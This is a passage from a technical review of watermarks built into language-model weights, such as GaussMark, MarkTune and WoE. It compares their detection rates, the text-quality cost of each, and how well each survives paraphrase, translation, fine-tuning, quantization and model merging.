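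1. Add GaussMark noise at a reduced strength, with σ at 0.6 times the typical size of the weights instead of 1.0.
2. Have the model write eight continuations of each prompt from a collection of web pages.
3. Compute the GaussMark score ψ of each continuation, using the clean model and the key.
4. Compare each score with the average of its group of eight. Adjust the weights to make the continuations with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
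5. At the same time, penalise the model for assigning low probability to human-written text.
6. Repeat for 200 training steps.

The training maximises

J = E[ψ(y)] − λL

where y is a text that the model writes during training, L is its cross-entropy on human text, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The detector is the same as GaussMark's, and its p-values remain exact.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalizes moving away from the original model. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is the wrong penalty here, because a stronger watermark necessarily moves the model away from the original. Their experiment on Qwen supports this. With the usual penalty, training produced a detection rate of 79.6 percent at a perplexity of 5.09, hardly better than GaussMark, and pushing detection to 94.0 percent raised perplexity to 5.46. With the penalty based on human text, the detection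 rate was 96.4 percent at a perplexity of 5.04.

MarkTune's gain doesn't come from better training data, since training the unmarked model on the same human text without the watermark reward did not improve its perplexity. Rewarding ψ without a penalty raised detection to 99.2 percent, but perplexity rose to 5.88. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the initial noise and trained the clean model directly, it learned to score highly by writing repetitive text. A stronger penalty stopped the repetition but left detection at 81.2 percent.

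A simplified analysis suggests why training can beat random noise. Suppose the model starts near the weights that best predict human text, and let δ be a small change to those weights. Zhao and colleagues approximate the objective, apart from a constant, as

gᵀδ − (λ/2) δᵀFδ

Here g describes how quickly the expected score rises in each direction, and the matrix F describes how sharply the fit to human text worsens. The best change is δ = F⁻¹g/λ, which is largest in directions where the score rises quickly and the fit worsens slowly. The gain in score is proportional to 1/λ and the loss of fit to 1/λ², so a small enough change raises the score with very little loss of fit. Random noise has the same kind of trade-off, as the previous section showed, but training also chooses the direction of the change.

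At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, MarkTune detected 80.0 percent of texts, about the same as KGW-1, while GaussMark detected 48 percent. MarkTune's improvement in detection over GaussMark is far larger than sampling error could explain. Its lower perplexity on Qwen (5.04 against 5.16) is less certain because the difference is little more than one standard error.

Watermarks are still hard to detect in short texts. MarkTune detected 41 percent of 50-token texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, 74 percent at 100 tokens and 96 percent at 200. Those rates imply typical scores of about 2, 3 and somewhat over 4, which roughly fits the rule that the score grows with the square root of length. Beyond 300 tokens, detection stayed at about 99 percent.

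The training took about 8 hours on four H200 GPUs for Qwen and 13.5 hours for Llama2. A provider does this once per marked model, and generation afterwards is as fast as before. But the reward depends on the key, so a provider that wanted a different key for each customer would have to train each copy separately, whereas plain GaussMark only needs a new draw of noise for each key.

### Diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

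The models discussed so far write from left to right and use all their weights for every token. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. KGW is hard to apply to them because its green list depends on the preceding token, which may still be blank. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2025) tested marking only the tokens whose predecessor was already filled in. On LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, this detected 63 percent of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The paper's own adaptation of KGW averages over the tokens that might fill the blank, and detected 99 percent at similar quality.

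GaussMark, one of the additional baselines, doesn't need the preceding token to generate marked text, since the noise is already in the weights. Detection is harder because one pass through a diffusion model doesn't give a text's log-likelihood. The model gives probabilities only for the blanks in a partly filled text, so a detector would have to estimate the log-likelihood, typically by averaging over many patterns of blanks, before it could compute a gradient.

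Mixture-of-experts models divide some layers into many small networks, the experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A watermark can therefore be confined to part of the text. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) proposes a method called WoE, in which the provider secretly picks three experts and trains them to favour a fixed green list. The detector runs a suspect text through the marked model to see which tokens pass through those experts, then checks whether the tokens that follow are green unusually often.

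WoE detected an average of 92.5 percent of 300-token texts across eight models, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Te Lintelo and colleagues report that WoE outperforms existing weight-embedded watermarks, including GaussMark, in both detection and preserved usefulness. They argue that watermarks such as GaussMark reduce usefulness more because they affect every token. WoE lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percent on average but raised perplexity by 14 percent. GaussMark raised perplexity by 5 percent on Qwen3-4B-Base, but that was a different kind of model, tested with shorter texts and at a lower detection rate.

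WoE also lacks GaussMark's exact p-values. When te Lintelo and colleagues set the threshold using only the clean model's own text, the detector wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of human texts on one model, against a target of 1 percent. They brought the rate close to the target by calibrating on four kinds of unmarked text, including human writing and the output of other models. A provider using WoE would need to collect such samples and hope that they resemble the texts it later tests.

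## How the watermark survives edited text and altered weights

Block and colleagues hope that GaussMark is a structural watermark. If it is, it should lose less of its signal than KGW when someone rewords a text but keeps its meaning. This reasoning doesn't apply to random changes.

### Random edits

Block and colleagues inserted random tokens into watermarked texts, deleted tokens at random, or replaced them with random ones, then ran the test at a false positive rate of 5 percent. How much power the test lost depended on the model and the kind of edit. On Llama3.1-8B, the test kept significant power even with half the tokens corrupted, but KGW-1 and KGW-2 were significantly more robust to all three kinds of edit.

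Differences between the two detectors probably explain much of this gap. In the version of KGW tested, a token's colour depends only on the token before it, so one substitution spoils the evidence from at most two tokens. GaussMark's detector runs the model over the whole text, so a nonsense word changes the context of every later token. The nonsense word also tends to add a large gradient, because the model assigns it a very low probability. That gradient is unrelated to the key, so it lengthens g without improving its alignment with ξ, which lowers ψ.

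Block and colleagues reply that these edits are unrealistic because they ruin the text, which is fair, since few people would hand in an essay with random words scattered through it. Zhao and colleagues ran a milder test, replacing a fifth of the words with dictionary synonyms. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, GaussMark's detection rate on Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 78.8 to 38.4 percent, while KGW-2's fell from 99.8 to 82.6 percent. They report that even these substitutions substantially reduce text quality, presumably because automatic synonyms often don't fit the sentence.

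Cutting tokens from the beginning did less harm in Block and colleagues' tests, and much of the loss came from having less text to test. This matters when someone copies only part of a model's answer.

The rank-reduced variant was generally less robust to random edits and translation than ordinary GaussMark. Block and colleagues don't know whether this is inherent in the method or a result of the settings they chose.

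### A fresh key for every token

Block and colleagues also propose a variant with a proof of robustness. For a text of K tokens, the provider draws K independent noise vectors and adds the vector ξ_k to the clean weights just for token k. The detector then computes a separate score for each token:

Γ_k = ⟨ξ_k, g_k⟩ / (σ‖g_k‖)

where g_k is the gradient of that token's log-probability given the text before it. In an unmarked text, a share α₀ of these scores should exceed Φ⁻¹(1−α₀) by chance. The detector flags the text if at least a share 1−λ′ of them do, with λ′ set so that this is more than α₀. Each token therefore gets one vote, and a single nonsense word can't swamp the rest.

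Suppose that the test on a single marked token misses it with probability at most β₀, and that random substitutions affect at most a fraction λ₀ of the tokens. The proof shows that both error rates shrink exponentially with K, provided that

λ₀ + β₀ < λ′ < 1 − α₀

Block and colleagues did not test this variant, and the condition is hard to meet. Every token must carry a useful signal in every context, but a token that the model was certain to write carries none, and an average token carries very little. If a 200-token text scores about 3 in total, each token contributes a shift of about 3/√200 = 0.21 standard deviations. At that strength, α₀ + β₀ can't go below about 0.92, so the proof covers substitutions of at most 8 percent of the tokens. Even without edits, the proof requires nearly 2,000 tokens for a false positive rate of 1 percent and a power of 90 percent. The bound is conservative,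 and the test itself might need far fewer.

The proof also has a gap because it assumes that an unedited token has an unedited context, while the detector computes the gradient from the edited text. The variant gives up GaussMark's main practical advantage, because the provider would have to change the weights at every step of generation. Ordinary software would no longer produce marked text, and the provider could not build the mark into a released model.

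### Translation and paraphrase

Roundtrip translation is a more realistic test. Block and colleagues used software to translate texts into French and back, then measured the AUC, the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unwatermarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | GaussMark | KGW-1 | KGW-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.798 | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.862 |
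| Phi3.5-Mini | 0.720 | 0.735 | 0.859 |

KGW-1 is the fairer comparison, because it and GaussMark were about equally detectable before translation. GaussMark had a clear lead on Llama. On the other two models, each method led once by a small margin, and the KGW figures come from only 100 prompts. KGW-2 did best throughout, but it started with a stronger signal and lowers text quality more.

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 500 texts per scheme. They altered the texts with a paraphrasing model, at a light and a heavy setting, and by translating them through French. The table gives detection rates on Qwen3-4B-Base at a 1 percent false positive rate.

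| Scheme | Unedited | 20% of words deleted | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 36.6% | 43.8% | 13.8% | 57.4% |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 48.4% | 85.2% | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| KGW distilled into the weights | 76.2% | 58.2% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| KGW-1 | 96.4% | 33.0% | 14.2% | 2.6% | 24.2% |
| KGW-2 | 99.8% | 74.6% | 37.2% | 3.8% | 55.2% |
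| SynthID | 98.6% | 89.0% | 57.6% | 7.4% | 81.8% |
| Gumbel-max | 98.0% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 14.6% | 84.6% |

A watermark can stay detectable after edits because its signal resists rewording or because it started with a strong signal. Comparing schemes with similar detection rates on unedited text helps separate these explanations. GaussMark and the distilled version of KGW both put the mark in the weights, and their detection rates on unedited text were within three points of each other. Distilled KGW was ahead by 22 points after deletions, but GaussMark was ahead by 16 after light paraphrase and by 17 after translation, as the structural claim predicts.

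The evidence is weaker on Llama2-7B. Before any editing, GaussMark detected 71.2 percent of texts, 13 points more than distilled KGW, but after light paraphrase both detected about 24 percent. KGW-2 detected 32.2 percent of the paraphrased texts, though it had done worse than GaussMark on Qwen. After translation, GaussMark still led distilled KGW by 11 points and was about level with KGW-2.

Gumbel-max, a token-level scheme, detected 74.8 percent of lightly paraphrased texts on Qwen and 70.0 percent on Llama2, far more than GaussMark. So a strong token-level watermark can survive rewording better than a weak structural one. MarkTune is a fairer comparison, because its detection rate on unedited text is close to Gumbel-max's. After light paraphrase, MarkTune detected 85.2 percent on Qwen and 83.6 percent on Llama2, leads of about 10 and 14 points over Gumbel-max. After translation, its lead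 was 1 point on Qwen and 4 on Llama2.

In these results, a GaussMark-type signal usually survives rewording better than a token-level signal of similar starting strength, but plain GaussMark often starts too weak to benefit. The signal may survive better because the noise affects which details and ideas the model tends to produce, and a paraphrase keeps many of these, though neither paper tests that explanation directly. Heavy paraphrasing defeated every scheme most of the time, and MarkTune missed about three-quarters of the texts on both models.

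### Why released weights must survive changes

Altering an open-weight model can weaken the watermark in everything the altered model writes, whereas editing a text affects only that document. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call durability, which means that the mark should remain detectable after common changes to the weights. These include compressing a model to fit the user's hardware, training it further for a special task, and combining it with another model. Most people who make such changes aren't trying to remove a watermark.

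A provider that releases the marked weights must also keep the clean weights secret, because anyone who had them could recover the key or run the clean model to get unmarked text. The provider therefore has to add the watermark before it first publishes the model. Watermarking Llama2-7B now would not be useful because its clean weights are already public, so experiments on that model only simulate a release in which the clean weights are private.

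Publishing a model similar to the clean one would also be risky. If a provider released an unmarked base model and then a marked version trained for chat, the difference between their weights would be the noise plus the changes from training. Those changes are usually much smaller than GaussMark's noise, so the difference would nearly reveal the key.

Secrecy also means that a provider can't let the public run the detector on their own computers, since it needs the clean weights.

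### Compression and further training

In February 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama2-7B with GaussMark, altered the model in several ways, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test detected 99 percent of the unaltered model's texts. They chose this lenient rate because existing watermarks for open-weight models were too weak for a stricter one. With 100 texts per version, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

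Compression barely reduced detection of the watermark. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and detection stayed between 95 and 99 percent, even at 4 bits per weight. With pruning, which sets some weights to zero, detection was 98 percent when a fifth of the weights were removed and 91 to 97 percent when half were removed. Both techniques aim to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark.

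Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new text, did much more damage:

| Training text | Method | After 500 steps | After 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | All weights | 48% | 29% |
| Maths problems | All weights | 69% | 66% |
| Maths problems | LoRA | 97% | 96% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. On general web text, GaussMark's detection rate was 86 percent after 500 steps of LoRA.

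The results for models fine-tuned on maths overstate the watermarks' durability, because Gloaguen and colleagues measured them on news articles. When they tested answers to maths questions instead, none of the watermarks was durable. This test is more relevant because someone who trains a model on maths will mostly use it for maths. Fine-tuning also weakened other schemes. Distilled KGW fell to 35 percent after 500 steps of full training on web text and 22 percent after 2,500. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that no existing method was durable enough.

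In the LoRA experiment on web text, the add-on matrices were in the attention part of each layer, while GaussMark's noise was in a feed-forward matrix. The noise was therefore unchanged, but the test missed 14 percent of texts instead of 1 percent. Evidently, other parts of the model can learn to counteract the noise's effect on the text. A provider with access to the altered weights could still find the noise in them, but the text alone would give weaker evidence.

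Zhao and colleagues repeated the LoRA test with up to 1,500 steps on web text. MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than GaussMark's or distilled KGW's, and because it started higher, only MarkTune kept substantial power at the end. The test may favour MarkTune somewhat. The new training text came from the same collection MarkTune had already used to preserve text quality, so further training on it may have changed the model less.

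They also found that MarkTune remained detectable after 8-bit quantization, pruning and merging at the settings they tried. In a distillation test, they trained an unmarked model of the same architecture to imitate a marked model's output probabilities. Most of the watermark's detectability carried over to the imitator's text, although they had not added the noise to its weights. This is useful to a provider worried about others copying its model.

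### Merging with the clean model

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models, often to join their skills. The effect on GaussMark is easy to work out. If a person averages the marked model with the clean one, giving the clean one a share t, the result is

(1 − t)(θ + ξ) + tθ = θ + (1 − t)ξ

Merging leaves the clean weights unchanged and multiplies the noise by 1 − t. If the noise is small enough for the linear approximation behind ψ to hold, the typical score shrinks by the same factor, so an even merge (t = 1/2) halves it.

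Gloaguen and colleagues' merging results allow a check. A detection rate of 99 percent at a threshold of 1.64 implies a typical score of about 4.0, if scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying 4.0 by 1 − t gives the following predictions:

| Share of the clean model | Predicted detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 97% |
| 30% | 87% | 82% |
| 50% | 63% | 68% |
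| 70% | 32% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% |

The fit is good, given only 100 texts per measurement. The merges used SLERP, which interpolates between the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, but the difference is small for GaussMark.

The merging formula's effect is larger for the last-layer scheme of Christ and colleagues, which kept a detection rate of 93 percent after an even merge. The clean model has no last-layer bias, so SLERP combines the noise with zeros. This leaves 71 percent of the noise instead of half, according to Gloaguen and colleagues' formula. Some of the scheme's apparent durability therefore comes from how the models were merged.

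Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested GaussMark on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the stricter false positive rate of 1 percent. Detection fell from about 89 percent to about 34 percent after an even merge with the unmarked model. If the merge halved the detection score, the expected rate would be 29 percent. Detection fell further for distilled versions of Gumbel-max and of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, from just under 90 percent to about 7 and 2 percent, respectively.

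However, an outsider needs the clean weights for this merge, and a provider using GaussMark would keep them private. More typical merges combine several models that descend from the same marked release. Each contains the same noise, apart from whatever fine-tuning has changed, so averaging them should leave it nearly intact. Scharff and colleagues tested such merges only with distilled KGW, and found that merging with the clean model usually weakened the watermark more, at least under SLERP and simple averaging.

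Scharff and colleagues also propose a remedy. They simulate a merge at every step while training the watermark into the model. For distilled Gumbel-max, this raised detection after an even merge from about 7 percent to 88 percent, with little change in text quality before merging. They leave GaussMark for future work because, they say, their method would require backpropagating through its detector. MarkTune may avoid this problem because it uses the detector's score only as a reward. A provider could reward high scores on text from a simulated merge, though neither paper tests this.
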